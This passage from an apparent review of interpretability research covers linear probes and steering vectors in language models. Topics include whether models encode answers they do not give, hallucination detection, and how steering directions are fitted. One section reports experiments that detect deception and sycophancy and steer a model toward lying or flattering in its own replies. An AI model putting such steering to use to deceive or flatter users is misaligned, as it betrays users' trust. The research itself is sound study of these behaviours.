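In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, the labels may do more of the work. Its prompts assign a word to one key (KEY1 = [apple]) and another word to a second key (KEY2 = [banana]), with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and then ask for KEY1. The filler also repeats the wrong word 12 times. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, chose the right word among about 50 candidates in a quarter of the trials. The figure of 73.9% for the probe, given earlier, comes from the trials in which the model named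 a wrong candidate, and it is the best of four conditions:

| Task | Filler tokens | Probe accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys, asks for the first | 256 | 73.9% |
| Two keys, asks for the first | 512 | 39.0% |
| One key with three successive values, asks for the first | 256 | 35.4% |
| One key with three successive values, asks for the first | 512 | 12.4% |

All four are well above the chance rate of 2%. But the question never changes within a task, so the probe learns from its labels to report the first value, whereas the model has to work out from the question which value to report. The results show that the first value is readable in the final layer, but not that the model had identified it as the answer. Prompts that sometimes ask for KEY1 and sometimes for KEY2 would distinguish between these two possibilities.

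The study also compares the probe only with the model's top choice, not with a decoder trained on the logits, so "apple" may have had the second-highest logit. Unlike this comparison, the ranking in *Inside-Out* gives credit for second place. The failure is also specific to the model, since Gemma 2 2B was right 99.5% of the time with two keys and 256 filler tokens.

### A comparison without a trained probe

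Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, avoid the problem of labels almost entirely. They studied models that take images and text, chiefly LLaVA-OneVision 7B. For each image, they averaged the image tokens' values, which are the content that tokens pass on in attention, into one vector. To answer a question such as which of two pictures shares the style of a third, they picked the picture whose vector had the higher cosine similarity with the third picture's vector.

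Their headline finding is that on 33.3% of the art-style questions this method was right and the model's own answer was wrong. That number needs some care, because each question has only two options. A coin toss in place of the image values would have been right on 23% of the questions while the model was wrong. Adding up their categories gives a better comparison:

| Task | Questions | Options | Image values right | Model right |
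|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 234 | 2 | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Visual similarity | 271 | 2 | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| Matching points between images | 200 | 4 | 41.0% | 36.0% |

The gap in art style is 27 points, and the model does little better than guessing. If the two methods' errors were independent, the image values would be right and the model wrong on about 37% of these questions, so the observed 33.3% provides little information beyond the two accuracies.

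The similarity rule uses no labels, but the researchers supplied it. The images come before the question in the prompt, and a token can only draw on earlier tokens, so the image values can't contain an answer to the question. They contain the information needed for an answer, but the model would still have to compare the images. It may fail at that comparison rather than at reporting a result it has already computed.

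### Truth or recall

In an influential earlier paper, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argued that models encode correct answers they do not give. Several of these researchers also worked on *Inside-Out*. The team trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using four models and ten datasets. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at that position reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best logit-based score and 0.74 for P(True).

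Orgad and colleagues then used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error, including cases where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The researchers concluded that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

In the paper's transfer tests, a probe trained on one dataset usually scored above chance on another, but rarely by more than the logits alone could explain. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The probes therefore don't appear to detect a single "truth" variable.

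Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct may be detecting guesses instead of truth. If a model has not learned who made the B58, its hidden states might be typical of guessing, and a probe could learn to flag those states. It would then detect many errors without any information about the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues raise this point about earlier work, and their design largely deals with it. Doubt about a question affects all its candidate answers, so it can't explain why the probe ranks the correct ones higher. They also trained their probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. They argue, but did not test, that a probe trained on the model's ordinary successes and failures might detect whether the model has learned the answer instead of which answer is right.

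*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents direct evidence for a version of this worry. The paper proposes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it associates with the subject. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears with Chicago in training text. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" gives a wrong answer based on a real association, whereas a model that invents a birthplace for an obscure person has no association to draw on.

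To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. On 12,293 factual prompts, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Existing detectors distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was 0.48 to 0.69, which is no better than chance at the low end. Training the model to refuse instead of giving a wrong answer also worked less well for associated errors. It learned to refuse 82% of the unassociated cases but only 33% of the associated ones.

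A good overall score can hide this weakness. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on those and 0.90 on the rest would still reach 0.85 overall, the figure Orgad and colleagues report for trivia questions. Associated errors made up a larger share, 29%, among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, which people are likely to ask about.

Associated errors and correct answers are similar partly because of how Cheang and colleagues defined the categories, as they acknowledge. They selected associated errors for their strong dependence on attention to the subject, so a strong flow of attention from the subject is expected. But disturbing the hidden states of the subject or of the last token also affected both categories in similar ways, which the selection did not guarantee. The selection also does not justify the detectors' failure to tell the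 two categories apart, because a probe that detected truth would do so however the model arrived at its answer.

The earlier study's results on error types support the same conclusion. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise what kind of error a model was prone to on each question. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

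This objection weakens *LLMs Know More Than They Show* more than *Inside-Out*, because Cheang and colleagues compared the model's answers to different questions, whereas K compares candidate answers to the same question. Still, a probe that tracked only the strength of association could get a good K, because the right answer is often the one most closely associated with the subject. The Volvo example is slight evidence against this explanation, since "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, though "Volvo" appears in the question. One could test this directly by computing K only on associated errors, with the tempting wrong answer among the candidates.

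### Concepts the model is told not to mention

In the studies above, models gave wrong answers when they did not express information that probes could decode. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied a case where the model should leave a concept out in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", with or without the instruction "Do not mention white bear". They used 17 concepts and 136 contexts, and trained probes on sentences that did or did not contain each concept.

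When told to avoid a concept, the model never named it, compared with 10% of the time with no instruction and 48% when asked to include it. Yet at the last token, the probe's score for the concept was up to 0.28 higher than with no instruction. The difference peaked at layer 3 and shrank in later layers. When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged the hidden states over all tokens, the concept stayed readable through nearly the whole network.

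The averaged result is weak evidence that the model does more than read the prompt, since the average includes the tokens of the instruction that names the bear. To address this, a further test used instructions that only described the concept, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probe's score still rose strongly, by up to 0.53. The probe is therefore not merely detecting the word, but the increase could still come from reading the prompt, because a model that understands the description will represent a bear.

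The generated texts were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts written without the instruction (standardised difference 0.23). Ramnauth and Scassellati note that their data do not establish what causal role the readable concept plays. A model may need to represent a word to avoid it, in which case writing the decoded concept into the output would violate the user's instruction.

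### Causal direction and Yes/No answers

*Causal Tongue-Tie* reports one of the largest gaps between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, and also tests edits along a readout direction. It uses short stories with Yes/No questions about cause and effect. In 80 items, the story contradicts common sense, for example by saying that smoking prevents lung cancer. The researchers trained a linear probe on items that agree with common sense and applied it unchanged to these 80. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time, which is about as accurate as guessing.

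Probes trained on random labels scored 30 to 36 points lower, so the probe's accuracy was not simply due to its being flexible enough to fit any labels. The labels also partly coincide with the format of the question, as the researchers concede, so a probe could score well by recognising the format. To remove this confound, the researchers wrote six families of controlled stories, with 24 items in each. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's own answers were both correct on every item, so the large gap found with the more doubtful labels was absent.

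A model's answers can also express the information in one question format but not in another. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 98.8% of the items when it had to choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one the other way. The correct arrow was always option A, but a general preference for A can't explain this accuracy, because the model picked A less than 40% of the time when the same letters labelled the options "Yes" and "No".

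The researchers based the edits on pairs of prompts that differ in causal direction, not on the probe's weights. They subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other and found the direction that accounts for most of these differences. They made all the edits below at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, its last layer.

Removing this direction made the model's output probabilities for the two prompts in a pair much more alike. Their divergence fell by 96% over 30 pairs, compared with 32% for a direction from nonsense stories and under 1% for a random one. The direction therefore affects the output, but the divergence measures only how much the two outputs differ, not whether either is correct.

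Changing the hidden states along the direction barely changed accuracy. The researchers set each state's position along it to the average for common-sense items, and then to a value two standard deviations higher. Accuracy went from 50.0% to 51.2% with the first setting and 48.7% with the second, and these changes were no larger than those with control directions. With 80 items, the test could not have detected a change of less than about ten points.

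Accuracy is also a poor measure of this edit because the edit moves every item towards the same value, like steering every story about Lena's ticket towards "blue". The share of "Yes" answers is a better measure, and it rose from 67.5% to 71.3% under the stronger edit, a net change of three answers out of 80. At these strengths, the direction therefore has little effect on the answer.

Two further edits used the 42 items that the model had answered wrongly. The first added the average difference between the states of correctly answered common-sense items and the states of these 42, which corrected 8 answers. The second replaced the whole last-token state with that of a matched common-sense item, which corrected 24, compared with 13 when the replacement came from a random item. The researchers took the 24 corrections as evidence that the full state carries enough information to change the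 answer. But after the last layer, the model only normalises the state and applies the unembedding, so the replacement state reproduces the answer to the item it came from. The edit therefore succeeds whenever that answer is the one required, whether or not the original state contained it.

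## How the way a direction is fitted changes what it can do

Logistic regression and the difference of means usually give different directions for the same labelled hidden states. Two studies from 2023 compared them as steering vectors for truthfulness, and the difference of means did better overall in both. Many researchers have since used logistic regression for reading and the difference of means for writing as a rule of thumb, but later experiments support only part of this rule.

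### Early results on truthfulness

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each attention module has many heads that work in parallel, and they trained a linear probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. While the model wrote its answers, they added a vector to the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes. They tried different kinds of direction for this vector and tuned the strength of the edit separately for each.

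The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment".

| Direction added | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Change in predictions on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

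The difference of means raised the score by 11.8 points, while the probe's weights raised it by 4.3. The difference of means also produced a larger divergence between the edited and unedited models' next-word predictions (last column). But each direction was applied at its own best strength, so the probe's weights did not do worse just because the edit was too weak.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fitted directions on simple statements about cities or numbers, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The model had to label each test statement as true or false. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to its hidden states at the end of false statements or subtracted it at the end of true ones. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently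 as it did true ones, or called true statements false as confidently as it did false ones. The table averages their results over four training sets.

| | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | LLaMA-2-70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Difference of means | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction had about three times the effect of the other probe's direction, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the gap in effect nearly disappeared.

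Some of the gap in the smaller model may come from the length of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that the edit gave the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. For a probe direction w of length one, the edit's length is w·(μ₁ − μ₀), or the distance between the class means times the cosine of the angle between w and the difference of means. A probe direction with a cosine of 0.3 therefore gets an edit 30% as long as the one along the difference of means. Li and colleagues tuned the strength, so this objection doesn't apply to their result.

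Marks and Tegmark also fitted a difference of means on text that contained no facts, contrasting passages that ended in a likely word with passages that ended in an unlikely one. On some datasets, probes trained on this text did worse than chance at recognising true statements. Yet in the 13B model the difference-of-means direction had an effect of 0.70 from false to true, more than any of the logistic directions. The Spanish test may have favoured this direction, because a statement's truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 there. Marks and Tegmark list the result among their unanswered questions.

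In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. The two directions detected concepts almost equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.942 for the difference of means and 0.940 for the probe. To score steering, they had a language model rate each text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, then took the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The difference of means scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098, both far below the 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt.

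### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested the rule of thumb in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three behaviours: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). A probe gives one score for a reply of many tokens, so they also varied how it pools the tokens. It used only the last token, averaged over all of them, or learned a weight for each.

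They tested all five directions as detectors and three of them as steering vectors. To measure steering, they edited the model's hidden states on a transcript and asked it whether the assistant in the transcript had shown the behaviour. The effects below are on Marks and Tegmark's scale and come from edits twice as long as the gap between the classes. The test sets differ from the training data, though in the sycophancy set the format stays the same and only the topic changes, to arithmetic.

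| Direction | Deception: AUROC | Deception: effect | High stakes: AUROC | High stakes: effect | Sycophancy: AUROC | Sycophancy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, average | 0.706 | 0.04 | 0.774 | 0.32 | 0.825 | near 0 |
| Difference of means, average | 0.654 | 0.35 | 0.737 | 1.34 | 0.802 | erratic |
| Logistic, learned weights | 0.657 | 0.21 | 0.755 | 0.68 | 0.861 | 0.77 |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.669 | not steered | 0.687 | not steered | 0.879 | not steered |

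For deception and high stakes, logistic regression with averaging gave the best detector, while the difference of means gave the best direction for steering. The advantage in detection was small, and on a second deception test set the difference of means scored slightly higher (0.992 against 0.974). The gap in steering was much clearer. On that second set, steering towards deception along the logistic direction made the model slightly less likely to call the transcript deceptive.

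Of the three directions Bajwa and Poesio steered along for sycophancy, logistic regression with learned weights was best at both detection and steering. They report a reversal because a fourth direction, a difference of means taken from the last token, was a better detector. But they never steered along that direction, so their results don't show whether it steers worse.

Pooling hidden states across tokens may explain why the averaged difference of means steered sycophancy so erratically. The training replies follow a template. When a user claims that the city of Bishkek is in Germany, the sycophantic reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the candid reply is the same except that it ends in "Kyrgyzstan". The hidden states before the country's name are identical in the two replies, so averaging over about a dozen tokens dilutes the difference at the end.

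If every pair matched this well, dilution would shorten the difference of means without changing its direction. But 29% of the non-sycophantic examples are replies that agree with a user who is right. The earlier tokens can therefore also differ between the classes in whether the user's claim was true, and averaging probably mixes this difference into the direction. Learned weights avoid much of this problem, and in one example the probe put 38% of its weight on the answer token. Steering along the last-token difference of means would directly test this explanation.

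### Judging a transcript and writing a reply

Bajwa and Poesio also removed the assistant's last reply, steered the model while it wrote a new one, and had another language model rate the result from 1 to 10. The ratings mostly changed little. For deception in role-playing scenarios, they stayed within 1.3 points of the unsteered rating of 6.7. For high stakes, steering with the difference of means raised the rating only from 1.67 to 2.38, although the same edit had changed the model's judgement of transcripts by more than the full gap between the classes. The main exception was high-stakes prompts like those in the training data, where the rating rose from 4.08 to 7.54.

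Bajwa and Poesio fitted the directions to transcripts that the model was reading, and chose which layers to steer by the effect on the model's judgement. An edit that makes the model represent a transcript as deceptive can change its answer to a question about deception. To make the model lie more, the same direction would also have to influence its choice of what to write, and the fitting does not require that.

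For sycophancy, the two measures gave opposite results. Adding the difference of means at the length of one class gap raised the sycophancy rating of the model's own replies from about 1 to 9.42, but moved the model's judgement in the wrong direction, by −0.92. In generated text, the difference of means had the strongest effect on sycophancy too, but the coherence rating fell to 4.17.

### Why least squares favours quiet directions

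Emneby and colleagues explain how a probe can read well along a direction that has no effect on the output. Their theory covers probes that predict a number by least squares, such as a person's birth year. They describe each hidden state by its coordinates along the principal components, which are uncorrelated across the data, so each coordinate's weight can be worked out separately. Let z_j be the coordinate for item j and f_j the number to predict, both with their averages subtracted. The probe chooses the weight w that minimises

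Σ(w·z_j − f_j)² + λw².

The second term is the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j·f_j. Dividing by the number of items n gives

w = cov/(σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance of the coordinate with the target and σ² is the coordinate's variance. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0.

In a finite sample, a coordinate unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it, typically about σ·σ_f/√n, where σ is the coordinate's standard deviation, σ_f is the target's, and n is the sample size. Ordinary least squares divides this covariance by σ², which leaves a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), so an unrelated coordinate gets more weight the less it varies.

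Suppose there are 8,000 items and the target has a standard deviation σ_f of 1. A useful coordinate with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target has a covariance of 1 with it. Its weight is that covariance divided by the coordinate's variance, or 1/4. A useless coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a covariance of about 0.00011 by chance, which gives it a weight of about 1.1. A penalty of λ = 10,000 adds 10,000/8,000 = 1.25 to the variance in both divisions. This reduces the useful weight to 0.19 and the useless one to about 0.00009.

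| | Useful coordinate | Useless coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.01 |
| Weight without penalty | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Typical contribution to the probe's prediction | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the useless coordinate contributes almost nothing to the prediction, because it hardly varies. It still has the largest weight, so an edit along the probe's direction changes mainly that coordinate. A model has thousands of coordinates, and many such weights can add up.

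### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested this on 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", which the model has to complete with the decade. They fitted probes for the birth year on the hidden state at layer 8, at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the component of the first person's hidden state along that direction with the second person's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its answer should move towards the 1980s. The intervention loss is the mean squared error, in decades, between the model's answer after the swap and the second person's true decade.

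They also fitted a direction with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS makes the swap along a trial direction, compares the model's output with the desired one, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent through the frozen model, without fitting a classifier to the hidden states.

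| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe has the lowest probe loss, but its intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no edit. The square roots of the intervention losses give typical errors of 3.7 decades for this probe, 2.7 for ridge and 2.5 for DAS, so even the best direction gives only partial control.

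Halving the loss is not strong evidence by itself. If the model's answers vary about as much as the true decades, an edit that made it name the average decade for everybody would also roughly halve the loss. The 400 individual swaps are more convincing because, with the ridge and DAS directions, the change in the answer mostly followed the change expected from the second person's birth year.

On Llama, an ordinary test on new data is enough to show that the unpenalised probe overfits. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, the probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's loss stayed at about 0.28. The unpenalised probe's loss in the table is low because the probe was tested on its training data.

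Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't always show whether edits along its directions will work. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's loss on held-out data, yet edits along its directions had almost no effect. One principal component held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. The variance along that component was about 10⁻¹⁸, so small that it may be only rounding error.

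The researchers tested whether the quiet directions in Llama were useful in combination by using DAS to search among the 100 components with the most weight in the unpenalised probe. DAS found no direction that changed the answer. The ridge probe gave little weight to the largest principal component, which had a variance of 25,570. The variance along the best ridge direction was 3.8, so ridge regression does not simply pick the components that vary most.

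Apart from the small transformer, the evidence comes from one language model and one attribute. Emneby and colleagues also tried about a dozen penalties and chose the one with the lowest intervention loss on the same data they report. They don't report which penalty gave the best held-out accuracy. Each ridge probe is trained only to predict the birth year, but choosing among the probes this way requires running the edits.

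### From one method to the other

In the formula for w, the penalty λ moves the direction between the two sides of the older debate, the difference of means and the classical best detector. As λ grows, the variance in the denominator stops mattering and the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a two-valued label are proportional to the difference of means. With no penalty, least squares on the same labels gives the classical best detector, the covariance-corrected direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) of linear discriminant analysis. On Llama, an intermediate penalty gave the best edits for birth years, and too strong a penalty made them worse again.

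Most probes are classifiers, which the theory doesn't cover, but the results in *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) fit the same pattern. They compared directions on 29 grammatical tasks in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For example, the next word should be "is" after "The author near the senators" and "are" after "The authors near the senators". They swapped one component of the hidden state between the two sentences and measured how much the log-odds of the two verbs changed.

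In every model, the logistic probe had a larger effect than the difference of means. In the largest model, the effects were 3.42 for the probe, 2.91 for the difference of means and 0.01 for a random direction. The covariance-corrected direction reached only 0.27. These logistic probes had a penalty on their squared weights, and in the three smallest models the researchers tried a range of strengths:

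| Model | No penalty | Best penalty | Strongest penalty tried | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Pythia-31M | 1.77 | 2.26 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.72 | 2.70 | 2.57 | 2.12 |

The last column comes from a separate set of sentences, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little. Without a penalty, the probe does worse than the difference of means in all three models (barely so in Pythia-31M), and with the best penalty it does better. As the penalty grows, a logistic probe's direction approaches the difference of means, which would explain why the effect then falls back towards the value in the last column. Arora and colleagues left open why the penalty helps, and the argument about quiet directions is a plausible answer.

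The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers tuned its penalty by the size of the effect, while the difference of means has nothing to tune. Earlier studies may have reached the opposite result partly because they compared the difference of means, which sits at one end of the penalty scale, with a logistic probe at a single arbitrary penalty.

### What DAS adds

DAS had by far the largest effect in the biggest Pythia model, at 9.95. To find out how much of this effect came from grammar the model had learned, Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, keeping the sentences but replacing the two correct continuations with arbitrary words, "dog" and "give". No model has learned to continue a singular subject with "dog", so an effect on this task shows what the fitting method can make the network do. After they subtracted the effect on the control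 task, the probe scored 3.79, the difference of means 2.85 and DAS 2.48.

Much of the advantage of DAS therefore comes from seeing the outputs during training. This makes it good for testing whether any single direction can write a variable, but poor for testing whether the model normally uses that direction. The original DAS paper gives another reason for caution, as it found a representation that perfectly matched the entailment relation between words, but closer study showed that it could be broken down into the identities of the words.

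For the birth years, the ridge probe's agreement with DAS is informative because the probe was fitted without using the outputs. The two methods had different training signals but gave directions 26° apart, whereas two random directions would be almost at right angles.

### Averaging several probes

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) improved a set of logistic probes in another way. It studied conflicts between a developer's system prompt and a user's message, for example when the system prompt asks for plain English and the user asks for JSON. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of such conflicts. The probes predicted which side the model was about to follow, rather than a correct answer it failed to give, so the experiment is about steering, not write-back.

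The covariance-corrected direction was the best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 92% for logistic regression and 81% for the plain difference of means. A classifier that saw only the kind of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%, so the difference of means was barely better than that. The three directions were not very similar. The average cosine between the difference of means and the logistic direction was 0.07.

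For steering, the researchers used four of the 41 conflicts and 768 replies per setting. They left out broken replies, such as endless repetitions, and counted how many of the rest followed the system prompt.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Replies that follow the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Covariance-corrected | 15.6% |
| One logistic probe per conflict, each used alone | 11% to 26% |
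| Average of the four probes, same strength | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes, best strength | 53.0% |

The best detector was almost useless for steering and caused refusals and repetition. The study didn't test steering with the plain difference of means, so it doesn't show whether that direction would have worked better than the probes.

Averaging may work for much the same reason as a penalty. Suppose each probe's weights are the sum of a part shared by all four conflicts and a part specific to one. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging four probes keeps the shared part intact and halves the length of the rest. If each specific part is three times as long as the shared part, averaging raises the cosine with the shared direction from 0.32 to 0.55. A single probe trained on all four conflicts pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well. Balp-Straffon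 and colleagues attribute this to its weights being dominated by the conflicts with the largest differences between classes.

Steering had no effect in two of the eight combinations, which covered each pair of conflicting instructions with either one in the system prompt. Some of the successes were superficial. When the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past, one steered reply switched to the future tense and stopped answering the question. The automatic check accepted it because it contained no past tense.

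### Choosing a direction for writing

No single fitting rule works best in all of these studies, and sometimes the choice makes little difference. For compassion, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between the logistic direction and the difference of means in two models. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more.

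The most consistent result in language models is that edits along a fully covariance-corrected or unpenalised least-squares direction had little effect on birth years, grammar or conflicts between instructions. This may not hold for other kinds of network. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) steered an image generator towards pictures of the kuvasz, a breed of dog. A classifier recognised the breed in 6.2% of the images steered with a difference of means and in 30.5% of those steered with a learned direction. In a simplified model with Gaussian classes, the paper's learning method also weights the class difference by the covariance. The paper reports this comparison of success rates for only one breed.

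Simple statistics of the hidden states aren't enough to make the choice either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the distance between positive and negative examples explained 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked.

Using the model's output to choose a direction is more promising. Wu and colleagues trained one vector both to detect a concept and, when added to the hidden states, to make the model write about it. It detected the concept about as well as the other methods (0.938) and scored 0.543 for steering, more than twice the difference of means' score. But a vector trained only to produce the desired text scored 0.026 for steering, the lowest of all, so using the output to fit a direction does not guarantee that it will steer well. Guo and colleagues used gradients to select existing features. On new prompts, removing these features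 changed the output more than removing features selected by correlation or probe weights.

For write-back, an experimenter can decode each item with the probe that is most accurate on held-out data and edit along a different vector. To choose that vector, the experimenter can set aside some items and use them to compare the difference of means with vectors fitted under several penalties.

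## Adding a readout direction to running language models: where it works and where it fails

Even carefully fitted directions control some variables but not others. Adding one vector can switch a model's replies from English to Chinese almost completely, while adding one that reliably decodes another variable may leave the output unchanged. A successful edit may make the model give a different answer, which is the change needed to correct the story about Lena's ticket, but it may instead make the model decline to answer or give the same answer in another format or language.

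### Code fences and invented countries

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared an easy variable with a hard one in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. When asked for JSON, a text format for data, the model always wraps it in a code fence, a marker of three backticks. The researchers subtracted the unembedding's vector for the fence from its vector for "{", which opens unfenced JSON. A hidden state's position along the resulting direction shows whether the reply will have a fence. Adding this direction at layers 20–25 removed the fence from every reply, while the JSON stayed valid and the answers stayed correct. The added vector was 0.6% as long as the hidden state, and none of 100 random vectors of the same length had this effect.

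This success is not very surprising because, apart from normalisation, a hidden state's position along this direction is the logit-lens score of "{" minus that of the fence. In late layers, this difference therefore indicates the choice the model is about to make, and adding the direction increases it. The edit controls style, but the model's output already expressed the information readable along this direction.

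The hard variable was whether an entity exists. The model made up an answer to about 70% of questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Yet a linear probe distinguished invented entities from real ones with an AUROC of 1 from layer 5 on.

To compare reading with writing, Galeone and colleagues built two more directions from unembedding vectors. The detecting direction is the average vector of five cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average of five confident ones, such as "Paris". The refusal direction is the average of four words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", minus the average of four typical of compliance, such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they tried. In Gemma, it was almost identical before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200, an angle of about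 83°). They take this consistency as evidence that the angle doesn't depend on the choice of words.

However, the word lists could produce most of it. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If all the words' vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, each shared word contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product, positively for "I" and "The" and negatively for "It", for a total of 0.05. Dividing by the lengths of the two directions, √0.4 and √0.5, gives a cosine of 0.11. The same lists would give about the same cosine in any model.

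A difference of means between the hidden states for invented and real entities avoids this problem because it doesn't use a word list. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. It detected invented entities perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more. A single sparse autoencoder feature was also a good detector, responding to 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model refused.

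The detecting direction built from cautious words worked better. It lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real entities. The effect may come from how the direction was built, since adding the vector for "Unfortunately" makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Unfortunately".

### A 15-degree rotation

Galeone and colleagues then tried to improve the detecting direction by turning it towards the refusal direction:

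d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_⊥,

where d_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to d_detect, rescaled to length one. With θ = 15°, the cosine with the refusal direction triples from 0.12 to 0.37, while the cosine with the detecting direction falls only from 1 to 0.97.

On new questions, adding the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for 30 obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for 30 plausible invented names such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Only one of 55 questions about real things was mistakenly refused.

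It is unclear how much the rotation itself contributed, because the paper doesn't report how the unrotated direction does on these questions. The two appear side by side only in a sweep over 20 invented entities, with the same strength throughout:

| Direction added | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Detecting direction | 17 |
| Rotated by 15° | 18 |
| Rotated by 45° | 18 |
| Rotated by 90° (nearly the refusal direction) | 16 |

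Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that differences of one or two refusals could easily be chance. The sweep therefore provides no evidence that the refusal direction steers better than the detecting one, although the paper's title and much of its argument depend on a difference between them.

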